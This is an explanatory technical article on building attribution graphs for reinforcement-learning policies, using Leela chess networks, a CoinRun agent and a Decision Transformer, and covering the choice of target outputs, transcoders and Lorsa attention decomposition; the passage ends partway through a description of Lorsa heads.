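# Attribution graphs for reinforcement-learning policies: tracing actions and value estimates through sparse features and attention

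## What an attribution graph of a policy is

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a neural network computes its output for one particular input. Its nodes are pieces of information present in the network, and its weighted arrows show the size and sign of each piece's influence on later ones, up to the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method to study language models, where the output is the next word. The same method works on a network that chooses actions, such as a chess program or a video-game agent. The output is then a preference among actions or a forecast of how well the situation will turn out. Many such networks are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by acting and receiving rewards.

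### Policies, logits and value estimates

Reinforcement learning describes a task in terms of states (the situation now), actions and rewards. A policy is a function from states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. In the standard definition, which *ReShap* (2026) repeats in a paper on interpretable reinforcement learning, training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards discounted:

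return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

The return is simpler in chess than in most tasks. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) sets γ to 1 and every reward before the end of the game to zero, so the return is the final score (1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss).

A neural network with a fixed menu of actions usually reaches its probabilities in two steps. It first computes a raw score for each action, the action logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities:

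π(a | s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

If three moves have logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. A common way to handle actions that the rules forbid, used in *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026), is to give them a large negative logit before the softmax, which leaves them with practically no probability.

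The value estimate is the network's prediction of the return from the current state. Game-playing networks often compute it alongside the policy. The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as a single network that takes in a board position and outputs a vector of move probabilities and one number for the chance of winning. The shared body of such a network is called the trunk, and the small modules that produce the two outputs are called the policy head and the value head. A researcher can trace an attribution graph from either head back into the same trunk.

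### The parts of a transformer

The transformer is the network design behind today's language models and some game-playing networks. It works on a list of tokens, each with its own vector of numbers. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. In the chess networks of the open-source project Leela Chess Zero, the tokens are the 64 squares of the board. According to the project's *Transformer Progress* (2024), the input for each square records which piece is there now and at each of the last seven half-moves, plus castling rights and a few other facts about the game.

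The running vector at a token is called the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds its output back, so information that an early layer writes can remain available to much later ones. A layer consists of attention, which moves information between squares, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each square separately by passing its vector through a row of simple units called neurons.

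Attention consists of several heads working side by side, and each head has two separable jobs. Its pattern is a table of weights that fixes, for every receiving square, how much each of the 64 squares will contribute. Its value route determines what those squares contribute. In symbols, the head adds Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W xⱼ to square i, where xⱼ is the vector at square j, A is the pattern and W is the value route. (The word "value" here has nothing to do with the value estimate, and "head" has nothing to do with the policy head. Both clashes are standard in the field.)

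In chess the patterns are often easy to recognise. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the receiving square is c1, which holds a white rook. One component of the pattern favours important pieces, another favours squares a rook's move away, and their sum singles out a pinned black knight on c5. The patterns can also be wrong. The Leela Chess Zero team found a head in layer 10 that seems to mark which enemy pieces can move to a square, but in one position it marked a knight on d4 as able to reach f6, which is not a legal knight move. The team guesses that the head checks for the right kinds of piece and the right kinds of distance, but not whether the particular piece can move that particular distance.

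The split between pattern and value route matters because a graph may cover only one of them. Ameisen and colleagues hold the patterns fixed as computed on the input under study, so their graphs account for the information that moved between tokens but not for why it moved there.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Neurons make poor nodes for the graph because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues give the usual explanation, which is superposition. A network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

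Suppose two neurons have to represent three facts about a chess position. "Knight under attack" raises the first neuron's activation, "open file" raises the second's, and "king in check" raises both by a smaller amount. As long as the three facts are rarely true at the same time, later layers can usually distinguish them from the two activations combined. But a person who inspects only the first neuron will find it active for both attacked knights and checks, and will struggle to say what it represents.

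Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, asked three chess players to score, from 1 to 5, how consistently different units in a Leela network responded. Neurons averaged 2.05. Sparse features, which are learned directions in the network's activations that are active on few inputs, averaged 4.15 when they came from MLP layers and 3.73 when they came from attention. The gap between neurons and features is large, although only three people scored them.

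In language models, it is less clear that neurons make poor nodes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds attribution graphs from neurons and argues that many features of transcoders, the usual sparse substitute for an MLP layer, are effectively neurons. At practical levels of sparsity, one family of transcoders scored higher than a sparsified set of neurons, and another did not. For the chess network, the players' ratings still support using learned features.

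### A graph with four nodes

Here is an invented graph for a position where White can mate on the back rank by moving a rook from e1 to e8.

```
white rook on e1 --2.0--> e8 attacked --1.5--> mate on e8 --1.2--> move Re8
                               |                                       ^
                               +------------------0.4------------------+
```

The first node is an observed piece, the next two are sparse features, and the last is the action logit of the move. Drawing the node "e8 attacked" means claiming that a particular feature is active at a particular square in this position. The name is an additional, weaker claim because an analyst inferred it from other positions where the feature was active.

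An edge represents one node's influence on another, and published graphs can measure that influence differently. In the convention of Ameisen and colleagues, the edge of 1.5 means that "e8 attacked" contributes 1.5 units to the activation of "mate on e8", and a negative edge would mean suppression. These edges are direct effects, which exclude any influence that passes through a third node. Lin and colleagues instead remove the earlier feature and record the proportional change in the later one, whether the effect is direct or passes through other nodes.

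A path is a claim about a chain of steps: the rook matters to the move because it attacks e8, and the attack matters because it makes mate possible there. Suppose "mate on e8" has a total activation of 2.0, with 1.5 coming from "e8 attacked" and 0.5 from nodes outside the drawing, such as the trapped king. Removing "e8 attacked" takes 0.4 from the move directly. It also removes three quarters of the activation of "mate on e8", which reduces that feature's contribution of 1.2 by 0.9. The total loss is 1.3, more than three times the direct effect. This calculation assumes that influence scales proportionally and that the attention patterns don't change, and a real network guarantees neither.

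Each graph explains a single number, as *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) points out, so explaining a rival move takes a second graph or a target that combines the two logits. Each graph also covers a single input. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues therefore compare graphs to "execution traces". A graph can show how a language model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds in general. They treat the circuits in a graph as hypotheses to test with intervention experiments. The drawing above would be a hypothesis about one rook and one mate, and a theory of back-rank mates would require many more positions.

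### From CoinRun to chess

Attribution, in the broad sense of dividing credit for an output among its causes, is older than these graphs. In an early application to reinforcement learning in 2020, researchers traced the outputs of an agent for CoinRun, a simple platform video game, back to objects on its screen. Full graphs of features were introduced in 2025, in work on language models. The method spread quickly. Lindsey and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, reported that several teams had re-implemented it and that the public site Neuronpedia had more than 7,000 graphs.

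Interpretability research on chess had developed separately. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that a Leela network internally represents future optimal moves and that its output depends on them in certain positions. They studied particular components but did not map the whole computation. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues combined the two lines of research. They trained sparse replacements for both the MLP layers (transcoders) and the attention layers (low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa) of a Leela network, and used them to draw graphs from board to move. Among other things, the graphs show information about a bishop's reach passing between squares. To their knowledge, nobody had decomposed both parts of a transformer in this way before. Their work is the fullest worked example of an attribution graph for a policy,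 although they call it a "reasoning pathway".

### The running case: Leela's BT4

The network in that study, BT4, has 15 layers, a residual stream 1,024 numbers wide and 32 attention heads in each layer. By Leela Chess Zero's count, it has 191.3 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model. The version that Lin and colleagues studied is public, and Leela Chess Zero's *Best Networks* page ranks it as the project's second strongest network, behind a newer BT4.

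In tournaments BT4 guides a tree search, a program that explores possible continuations before it commits to a move. The graphs concern the network alone, which takes in a position and scores every move in a single pass. Two groups have measured how well it finds forced checkmates in this searchless mode, on puzzles from the chess site Lichess:

| Mate in | Lin and colleagues | Miłosz and colleagues |
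| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 97.0% | 98.8% |
| 3 | 89.0% | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 77.2% |
| 5 | 70.7% | 58.0% |

The figures for mates in five differ by more than sampling error can explain. Miłosz and colleagues kept only puzzles whose mate takes exactly five moves, because the Lichess label also covers longer ones. That filter should have made the set easier, so it probably does not explain their lower score. A difference in scoring seems more likely, since they also required the top-ranked move to preserve the forced mate at every step. Either way, accuracy falls steadily as the mate gets longer.

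BT4's overall strength depends on the opposition. Lin and colleagues call it grandmaster-level and report a 5–0 result against a player rated above 2100. Miłosz and colleagues prefer "master", and their caution seems right. They point out that another searchless network was rated 2895 in blitz games against people on Lichess but only 2299 in a tournament of engines, and that nobody has tested any of these networks at classical time controls. Monroe and colleagues rate a Leela network with BT4's dimensions at 2374 on the engine scale when it plays its top-ranked move.

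The program can also choose moves with the value head, by trying each legal move and picking the one that leaves the opponent with the worst value estimate. Monroe and colleagues' network reaches a rating of 2466 this way, with roughly twenty times the computation. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) also found value-based play stronger on puzzles, typically by about 150 rating points.

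### Learning from reward and learning by imitation

Lin and colleagues describe BT4 as a product of self-play reinforcement learning, which is a more accurate description of its training data than of how BT4 itself was trained. In self-play, a network plays games against itself with the help of a tree search. The network's move probabilities guide the search, and its value estimates score the positions the search reaches. The number of times the search visits each move then serves as an improved policy. Training moves the network's predictions towards those visit counts and the game results, and the cycle repeats with the better network.

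Miłosz and colleagues state that the released BT4 network learned by supervised distillation, in which the Leela project fitted it to the visit counts and results of existing self-play games. Monroe and colleagues report training their network the same way, on games from a smaller transformer that searched 600 positions per move. BT4's preferences descend from reward, since winning and losing shaped the games and the searches, but the distillation did not adjust its weights in response to rewards that its own moves had earned. BT4 is therefore good evidence about policies distilled from search, and more indirect evidence about agents that learn online by trial and error. Miłosz and colleagues later fine-tuned BT4 on the results of its own play without search, which makes the fine-tuned network a closer match to those agents. It would be interesting to compare graphs of the same position before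 and after that fine-tuning.

Other game networks are further from reinforcement learning. Maia-3, from Monroe and colleagues, has nearly the same architecture as BT4 but was trained to predict the moves of human players in Lichess blitz games, which it does correctly 57.1% of the time. Maia-3 may have a feature for forks because people notice forks, and a feature that leads it to blunder may help it predict human moves. Othello-GPT, a small transformer that several interpretability studies have examined, was trained to continue transcripts of Othello games, not to win them. Results from both networks help show whether sparse features and graphs work on board games at all, but they provide little evidence about how reward affects a network's internal computation.

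## Choosing the output to explain: an action or the value estimate

An attribution graph traces one number back through a network, so the researcher must first choose that number. In language models it is usually the logit of the next word. A chess network outputs a logit for each legal move, often twenty or more, and a value estimate. The choice matters because a feature can have a large effect on one of these numbers and none on another.

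### Logits, probabilities and differences

The logit of a single move is the simplest target because the policy head outputs it directly. However, adding a constant c to every logit only introduces a factor exp(c) that cancels in the softmax, so only the differences between logits matter. A feature that adds 3 to the logit of every legal move would look important in a graph drawn from one of those logits, but removing it would leave every probability unchanged. The graph of the preferred move also misses any feature that only lowers the logit of a competing move, even if that feature is the reason the network prefers the move it does.

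A move's probability avoids both problems because it depends on all the logits together. But softmax flattens out near 0 and 1. A small change in a move's logit changes its probability p by p(1 − p) times as much, which is 0.25 times at 50% and about 0.01 times at 99%. The same feature therefore looks about 25 times weaker at 99% than at 50%. Lin and colleagues measure the effects of features on probability and concentrate on moves with probabilities above 25%, which they found less vulnerable to noise.

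The difference between two moves' logits cancels any constant added to all the logits, and it doesn't level off as a probability does near 0 or 1. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two moves' probabilities, or the log-odds of one move against the other. The drawback is that the researcher has to choose a second move for comparison.

Where no single rival stands out, the log-odds of a move against all the others will do:

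ln(p_a / (1 − p_a)) = z_a − ln Σ_{b≠a} exp(z_b)

For small changes, each rival counts in proportion to its share of the remaining probability. Jenner and colleagues used this measure on chess puzzles. When they replaced the activations at one important square in layer 10 with activations from an altered position, the log-odds of the best move fell by 1.88 on average. A drop of that size would take a move from 50% to 13%, but a move at 99% would only fall to about 94%, so the effect on the second move would look small if measured by probability.

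### One feature removed

A position from Lin and colleagues shows how much these measures can differ. White can checkmate immediately with Qxh7+, but BT4 gives a slightly higher probability to the pawn capture fxg7+. When the researchers removed a feature that marks White's pawn on g2, Qxh7+ became the more probable of the two. The logits and probabilities below are theirs, and the other rows are calculated from them.

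| Measure | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit of Qxh7+ | 2.04 | 3.53 | +1.49 |
| Logit of fxg7+ | 2.26 | −0.79 | −3.05 |
| Difference (Qxh7+ minus fxg7+) | −0.22 | 4.32 | +4.54 |
| Log-odds of Qxh7+ against all other moves | −0.9 | 2.3 | +3.2 |
| Probability of Qxh7+ | 28.8% | 90.6% | +61.8 points |

The probability of the queen move, Qxh7+, rose a great deal, but this doesn't show how much its own logit rose and how much other logits fell. The Qxh7+ logit gained 4.54 units on the logit of the pawn capture, fxg7+. Only 1.49 of those units came from a rise in the Qxh7+ logit, and the other 3.05 came from a fall in the fxg7+ logit. A graph of the Qxh7+ logit alone would therefore cover about a third of the reversal.

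This split also depends on the arbitrary zero point of the logits. If the intervention had also lowered every logit by 1, the queen move's share would be 0.49 and the pawn capture's 4.05, with the same total. The published logits and probabilities imply that the remaining legal moves, taken as one group, rose by about 0.2. Measured relative to that group, the queen move's share is roughly 1.3 and the pawn capture's roughly 3.2, so most of the shift still comes from the drop in the pawn capture's logit.

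Lin and colleagues also removed the pawn itself from the board. The probability of Qxh7+ became 91.7%, close to the 90.6% after removing the feature. By this measure, the feature seems to carry nearly everything the network uses about the pawn. The logits match less closely. Removing the pawn lowered the logit for fxg7+ to −2.29, whereas it was −0.79 after removing the feature. For a third candidate, Qxd7, the logit was −1.42 without the pawn and −2.24 without the feature. These differences have little effect on the probabilities because Qxh7+ has over 90% in both cases.

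The explanation also depends on which alternative the move is compared with. In the same position, the researchers subtracted twice the contribution of a feature linked to queen exchanges, which raised the probability of Qxh7+ by 3.62 percentage points and that of Qxd7 by 2.03. The log-odds of Qxh7+ rose by about 0.17 against all other moves, but by only about 0.04 against Qxd7. The feature affects whether the queen moves but has little effect on where it goes, so it would barely appear in a graph of the difference between the two queen moves.

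Drawing a separate graph for each move, as Lin and colleagues do, doesn't easily replace a graph of the difference between two moves. They compared the 100 most influential features for the network's top move with the 100 for its second choice. On average, only 7% of the features that appeared in either set appeared in both. That is surprisingly low if influence is measured by the effect on a move's probability. When two moves hold most of the probability, a feature that raises one move's probability tends to lower the other's, so a feature that ranks highly for one should rank highly for both. Perhaps the ranking kept the features that raise a move's probability and dropped those that lower it, although the published algorithm doesn't specify this. If so, each graph shows only the features that favor its move.

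The graph can also explain either the best move or the move the network prefers. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that their network solved, so the two were the same. In the g2 position, the network prefers fxg7+ to the best move, Qxh7+. A graph of fxg7+ traces the network's preference, and a graph of Qxh7+ traces support that was too weak to make it the preferred move. The difference between the two logits is the natural target for understanding the mistake.

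### Preference directions in a Decision Transformer

In a simple enough network, a logit difference breaks down exactly into contributions from the network's parts. One researcher used this decomposition to study a small Decision Transformer, a policy whose input includes the return it should aim for. The agent moved around a grid towards a goal square while avoiding walls and randomly moving obstacles. It could go forward, turn left or turn right.

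The network had one layer with two attention heads, and the researcher left out the usual normalisation steps so that each logit was a plain sum of contributions. The researcher then subtracted the output direction for "right" from the one for "forward" to get a "preference direction". Each component's contribution along this direction shows how far it pushes the agent to go forward instead of turning right. Little was lost by leaving out the third action, left, because its logit moved closely with the logit for right.

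The network receives two code numbers for the square ahead, one for the type of object and one for its colour. Each unit of the object code adds 0.27 to the preference for going forward, and each unit of the colour code subtracts 0.742.

| Square ahead | Object code | Colour code | Contribution to "forward" over "right" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty | 1 | 0 | +0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 |
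| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | +0.14 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | +1.42 |

This direct route from input to output steers the agent away from walls and towards the goal, but it doesn't help the agent avoid obstacles, which other parts of the network have to do. When the researcher disabled one of the attention heads, the agent began to hit obstacles even when its input specified a high return. Disabling the other head made the agent enter the goal from above when the input specified a return of −1, which it should have achieved by staying away from the goal. The researcher considered the work a proof of concept, not rigorous evidence. Its exact sums also depend on a linear final step, which the chess networks don't have.

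### When a move's logit is a product

The policy head in Monroe and colleagues' network scores each chess move by its starting square and destination. It converts each square's final vector into a vector q, which represents the square as a starting point, and a vector k, which represents it as a destination. A move's logit is the dot product of the starting square's q and the destination's k, divided by a constant. This gives a 64-by-64 table of scores, with an extra term for pawn promotions. The older Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied also multiplies two vectors, but first passes each square through small two-layer networks. It then sets the logits of illegal moves to minus infinity, so they can't serve as the alternative when explaining the difference between two moves' logits.

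The multiplication makes a common attribution method, gradient times input, count the logit twice. This method multiplies each quantity by the output's sensitivity to it. If q and k are single numbers instead of vectors, with q = 2 and k = 3, the logit is 6, ignoring the constant. Its sensitivity to q is 3, so q's attribution is 3 × 2 = 6. Its sensitivity to k is 2, so k's attribution is also 6. The attributions add up to 12, but they should add up to the logit, 6.

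Halving the attributions gives each square 3 and restores the total. Integrated gradients gives the same answer by averaging the sensitivities while both inputs grow from zero to their actual values. Both methods split the credit equally between the squares, which is a convention. Halving fails if the head adds constants to q and k before multiplying them, because gradient times input counts the product of q and k twice but a product of q and a constant only once.

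Another option is to hold one square fixed. With the destination fixed at 3, the whole logit of 6 is attributed to the starting square, and the graph shows why that square scores well given the destination. A second graph, with the starting square fixed, shows why the destination scores well given the starting square.

Researchers can also expand the product of q and k. If q = 1.5 + 0.5 and k = 2 + 1, with each part coming from a different feature, the logit is 3 + 1.5 + 1 + 0.5. The sum is exact, but each term belongs to a pair of features. With thirty features on each square, there are 900 pairs, far too many to read without heavy pruning.

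Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by removing a feature and rerunning the rest of the network, including the policy head. In the small example, removing q lowers the logit by 6, and so does removing k. These effects also add up to 12, but that isn't an error here, because the move needs both squares and losing either one removes its entire logit.

Qxh7+ and Qxd7 both start from h3, so the difference between their logits is q(h3) · [k(h7) − k(d7)], up to the constant. Anything on h3 that helps both moves equally cancels out, leaving the information that distinguishes the two destinations and whatever on h3 favours one of them. Moves with the same starting square also share more features. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, the overlap between the top two moves rose to 13.7% when both started from the same square.

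### From win, draw and loss to one number

In Monroe and colleagues' network, the value head averages the final vectors of all 64 squares, normalises the result and multiplies it by a matrix to produce 128 numbers. A ReLU then sets the negative numbers to zero, and a second matrix turns the result into logits for a win, a draw and a loss. The network takes in the board from the point of view of the player to move, so "win" means a win for that player.

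A graph needs one target, and the obvious candidate is the expected score. Softmax converts the three logits into probabilities, and then:

V = p_win + ½ p_draw

Some programs use p_win − p_loss as the value estimate, which runs from −1 to 1. This equals 2V − 1, so each effect on the output is twice its effect on V, but the relative sizes of the effects stay the same.

The difference between the win and loss logits is simpler but leaves out draws. If the logits for win, draw and loss are 1, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 42%, 42% and 16%, and V is 0.63. If a feature then raises the draw logit by 2, perhaps because it detects an endgame that is hard to win, V falls to 0.54. The difference between the win and loss logits is still 1, so a graph of that difference would not show the feature.

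For a graph built from linear contributions, the expected score itself needs a linear approximation. A small change in each logit changes V by p × (s − V) times as much, where p is the probability of that outcome and s is its score (1, ½ or 0). In the example before the draw feature acts, this gives:

change in V ≈ 0.155 × (change in win logit) − 0.056 × (change in draw logit) − 0.098 × (change in loss logit)

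A researcher can define the target for that position with these three weights. Like a move's probability, V responds little to changes in its inputs when it is near its extremes, so features in a completely won position will seem to matter little.

The earlier steps of the value head need similar care. Averaging poses no problem because it gives each square a fixed weight of one sixty-fourth. The ReLU is usually made linear by keeping each of its 128 units on or off, as it was for the input under study. This approximation fails when removing a feature switches a unit off. Suppose one feature contributes 3 to a unit's input and another contributes −2, so that the unit outputs 1. The approximation predicts that removing the first feature will lower the output by 3, but the output can only fall by 1, to zero.

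The value estimate applies to a position rather than a move. So when a program chooses moves by value, explaining why it preferred one move to another requires building a graph for the position after each move and comparing the two graphs.

### Tracing the value estimate in CoinRun

No known published graph traces sparse features to a value head. The nearest precedent is the 2020 study of CoinRun, which traced a value estimate back to one hidden layer. In this game, the agent crosses a randomly generated level, avoiding buzzsaws and enemies, to reach a coin at the end. The coin is the only reward, so the value estimate is roughly the probability of finishing the level, slightly discounted for delay. The policy was a convolutional network, a design for processing images, trained by reinforcement learning for about 2 billion time steps. It took a single small image and produced nine action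 logits and one value, so there were no separate outcome scores to combine into a value estimate.

The researchers worked from the third of the network's five convolutional layers, where they found the clearest detectors of objects. They used integrated gradients to divide the value estimate among that layer's activations A:

attribution = A × (average gradient of the value as the activations grow from 0 to A)

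These attributions add up to the value estimate minus the value the network would give if the whole layer were zero. Positive attributions raise the value estimate and negative ones lower it.

The layer had 32 channels at every position in the image, too many to inspect one by one. The researchers reduced them with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers as a combination of a few recurring patterns. They applied it to the attributions instead of the activations, so that it picked out patterns that were present in the image and also affected the value estimate. The resulting features corresponded to buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and agents or enemies moving right. This is not a full attribution graph, because it has a single layer of features and no connections between them.

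The method exposed some errors in the value estimate. In one frame, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because the network misclassified a curved shape in the background as a coin. In another, it dropped from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network misclassified the crouching agent as a buzzsaw. Both errors lasted a single time step and neither affected the agent's behaviour, so someone studying only the actions would have had no reason to look for them. A graph of the value estimate would have revealed both.

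To test the features, the researchers edited the network's weights so that later layers could no longer read a chosen one. They then ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures:

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

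The effects were large and mostly specific to the intended object. Collisions with right-moving enemies may have risen simply because enemies can change direction. However, the edited network must have had another way to detect some buzzsaws, since invisible buzzsaws caused the original network to fail on 32.2% of levels.

The features came from attribution to the value estimate, but the test measured the agent's actions. The test's success shows that the policy relied on the same object detectors. The attributions alone could not have shown this, because a network can use information to predict its reward without using it to choose an action.

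The signs of the attributions were less reliable. The buzzsaw feature sometimes had a positive attribution in one place and a negative one right next to it. The researchers suspected that correlations in the game caused this. Coins and long walls, for example, both appear at the end of a level. If the value should rise by 2% there, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both value estimates would be equally accurate, but in the second case the wall would have a negative attribution.

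A value estimate can also depend on information largely unrelated to the objects in the game. When the researchers trained an agent on only 100 levels, its value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorised how much time was left. The features behind this estimate responded to irrelevant parts of the background. Two researchers rated how interpretable the features were, and the average rating rose from 20% with 100 training levels to 84% with 100,000. The ratings were subjective and not fully blind, so the researchers treated them as illustrative.

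### Value-related features in Leela

BT4 has features that look like natural nodes for a value graph. Lin and colleagues describe two in the transcoder of its last layer. They tested the first, labeled "high value", against the rule that it should be active on every square when the predicted value is above 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. The rule held for 89.9% of the feature's sampled activations (its precision), but the feature was active on 41.6% of the squares where it should have been under the rule (its recall). The second, a "low value" feature for positions below −0.8, had a precision of 83.1% and a recall of 77.7%.

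These figures show a correlation with the value estimate, but its strength is hard to judge without knowing how often positions pass the two thresholds. They don't show that the value head uses either feature. A feature that detects an extra queen would also be active mostly in winning positions. Or the network might use the "high value" feature to choose moves, for instance to favour safe play when it is far ahead. The policy head and the value head both read the final vectors, so a feature's presence in the last layer doesn't show which head uses it.

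Removing the feature and measuring the change in V would show whether the value estimate depends on it. The experiment should be easy because no later layers could compensate for the removal. Lin and colleagues analyzed only the policy side of the network. Monroe and colleagues trained a transcoder on two middle layers of Maia-3 but did not trace its features to either head. A graph that ended at the value head would show whether the features that make a position look winning also select the winning move.

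### Targets inside the network

The target can also be a quantity inside the network instead of an output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* uses the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept from a network's internal activations. For a concept direction θ and a residual-stream vector x, the score is θ · x. The method, concept-targeted attribution, replaces the usual logit with this score and leaves the rest of the graph construction unchanged. The graph then traces what made the concept detectable on a given input, whether or not the output expresses it.

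The experiments used two small language models and four concepts, including toxicity and truthfulness. For each prompt, the researchers built one graph for the probe score and another for the next word, then removed the features that appeared in only one of them. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, removing the features found only in the probe graph lowered the average probe score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Removing the features found only in the word graph changed the next word every time and left the average probe score at 101.8.

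The separation was weaker for truthfulness. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the probe-only features lowered the score from 41.9 to 29.8 but also changed the next word in a quarter of cases. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the probe-only features had almost no effect on the score, so the graph failed to identify features that the score depended on.

The same substitution should work for a policy. Jenner and colleagues trained a probe that predicts where the player's next-but-one move will land, with 92% accuracy on their puzzles. A graph of the probe's score could trace how the network arrives at that future move. The probe multiplies the vectors of two squares, so gradient times input would count its score twice, as it does in the policy head. Such a graph would also need a separate check that the move depends on what the probe detects. For example, in the toxicity result, removing the features behind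 the score cut the score by more than half but did not change the model's next word.

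## Breaking the network's layers into sparse features

An attribution graph ends at a move's logit. The network doesn't supply the nodes that lead there, so researchers train a second, simpler model to imitate one part of the network while using only a few of its own units at a time. Each of these units is a feature, and the features active in the position under study become the candidate nodes.

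### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder reproduces an activation. It takes a vector x from one place in the network, converts it into a long list z of feature activations, most of them zero, and rebuilds x from that list:

z = σ(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D z + b_D

Each row of the encoder W_E is the direction that one feature detects in x, and each column of the decoder W_D is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. The b terms are constants, and the function σ sets most entries to zero. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make the squared error ‖x̂ − x‖² small. The list z is much longer than x, to leave room for the concepts that the network holds in superposition.

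Designs differ mainly in how they keep z sparse. The original method penalised the total activation, which also shrinks the surviving activations below their proper size (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*). Top-K avoids the penalty by keeping the K largest entries and setting the rest to zero. JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold, so the number of active features can vary between inputs.

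Lin and colleagues use Top-K for the chess network. Suppose K is 2 and the encoder produces scores of 0.2, 3.1, −0.4, 1.7 and 0.9 for five features. Top-K keeps 3.1 and 1.7 and sets the rest to zero, so the output is 3.1 times the second feature's decoder direction plus 1.7 times the fourth's, plus the constant. The fifth feature is dropped even though its score is positive. It would become active if the fourth feature's score fell below 0.9, even if its own score stayed the same. A node in a graph built from Top-K features can therefore appear or disappear because other features' scores changed.

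A transcoder has the same form but reproduces a layer's computation. It takes the vector x that enters an MLP and predicts the vector y that comes out:

z = Top-K(W_E x + b_E)

ŷ = W_D z + b_D

The training error is now ‖ŷ − y‖². A transcoder's features are computed directly from the MLP's input, and while a feature is active, its activation is a linear function of that input. This makes edges much easier to draw than with an autoencoder trained on the MLP's output. Such an autoencoder might contain a feature for "mate on e8", but it would not show how the MLP produced that feature from its input. We would still have to trace the feature through hundreds or thousands of neurons, each of which also responds to the rest of the input.

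It is unclear how much accuracy transcoders lose in exchange for this convenience. Shi and colleagues compare two sets of results on language models. Transcoders matched or beat autoencoders on GPT-2 small and two other models in the first set, but in the second they did worse than autoencoders trained on MLP outputs in all six tested layers of Gemma 2 2B. Differences in tuning could explain the disagreement.

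Both kinds of model also have dead features, which never make the top K. These features contribute nothing to the output, and training does little to improve them. According to Shi and colleagues, up to 90% of the features in a very large dictionary can be dead. A better initialisation and an extra loss that trains dead features on the remaining error cut the share to 7% in an autoencoder with 16 million features. Lin and colleagues use the same kind of extra loss but don't report how many features stayed dead.

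### One layer at a time, or several

The transcoder above covers one layer. If a concept persists in the residual stream, the transcoders of several layers may each learn their own version of it, and a graph will show a chain of nearly identical nodes. A cross-layer transcoder tries to avoid this by letting a feature write to the MLP outputs of its own layer and every later one. The prediction for layer m then adds up contributions from all layers ℓ up to m:

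ŷ_m = Σ_{ℓ≤m} W_D^{ℓ→m} z_ℓ + b_m

Shi and colleagues describe a case from language-model research in which a chain of seven steps shrank to a feature at the first layer.

The extra decoders add many parameters and take more compute to train. For a network with 15 layers, such as BT4, per-layer transcoders need 15 decoders and a cross-layer transcoder needs 120. With 16,384 features per layer and a residual stream 1,024 numbers wide, the per-layer transcoders have about 500 million parameters in total. The cross-layer transcoder has about 2.3 billion, roughly twelve times as many as BT4 itself. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for a language model with 16 layers and about a billion parameters. Training took 17 hours on eight H100 processors, and the stored activations took about 4 terabytes after compression.

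Cross-layer features can also hide intermediate steps. A feature in layer 3 may write directly to the output of layer 9 even though the original network computed that output using layers 4 to 8. This could matter a great deal in a policy, because a researcher who wants to know whether the network predicts the opponent's reply before it selects a move needs to see the steps in their real order.

Lin and colleagues train a separate substitute for each module, so their graphs show each layer's features separately, with some repetition. For example, three features in layers 1, 7 and 8 all carry information about where a bishop can move. The cosine similarities of their decoder directions range from 0.82 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random pairs average 0.17. A cross-layer transcoder would not merge these features, because they belong to attention and the transcoder replaces only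 the MLPs.

### Lorsa: splitting attention into one-number heads

Transcoders cannot represent the movement of information between squares, so attention needs its own substitute. The original heads make poor nodes for much the same reason as neurons. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* that one head can do several unrelated jobs and that several heads can share one job. They call this attention superposition. Their method, Lorsa, replaces a layer's few original heads with thousands of much simpler ones, only a few of which are active at each token.

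A Lorsa head works like an ordinary attention head except that it moves a single number. In the chess network, the calculation for head h goes as follows.

1. The head computes a query vector for the receiving square i and a key vector for every square j. The dot products of the query with the keys, scaled and passed through a softmax, give the pattern Aᵢⱼ. The weights for each receiving square add up to 1.
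2. The head multiplies each square's vector xⱼ by a fixed vector w_V to get one number, the value vⱼ = w_V · xⱼ.
3. The head's activation at square i is the weighted sum of these values: zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ.
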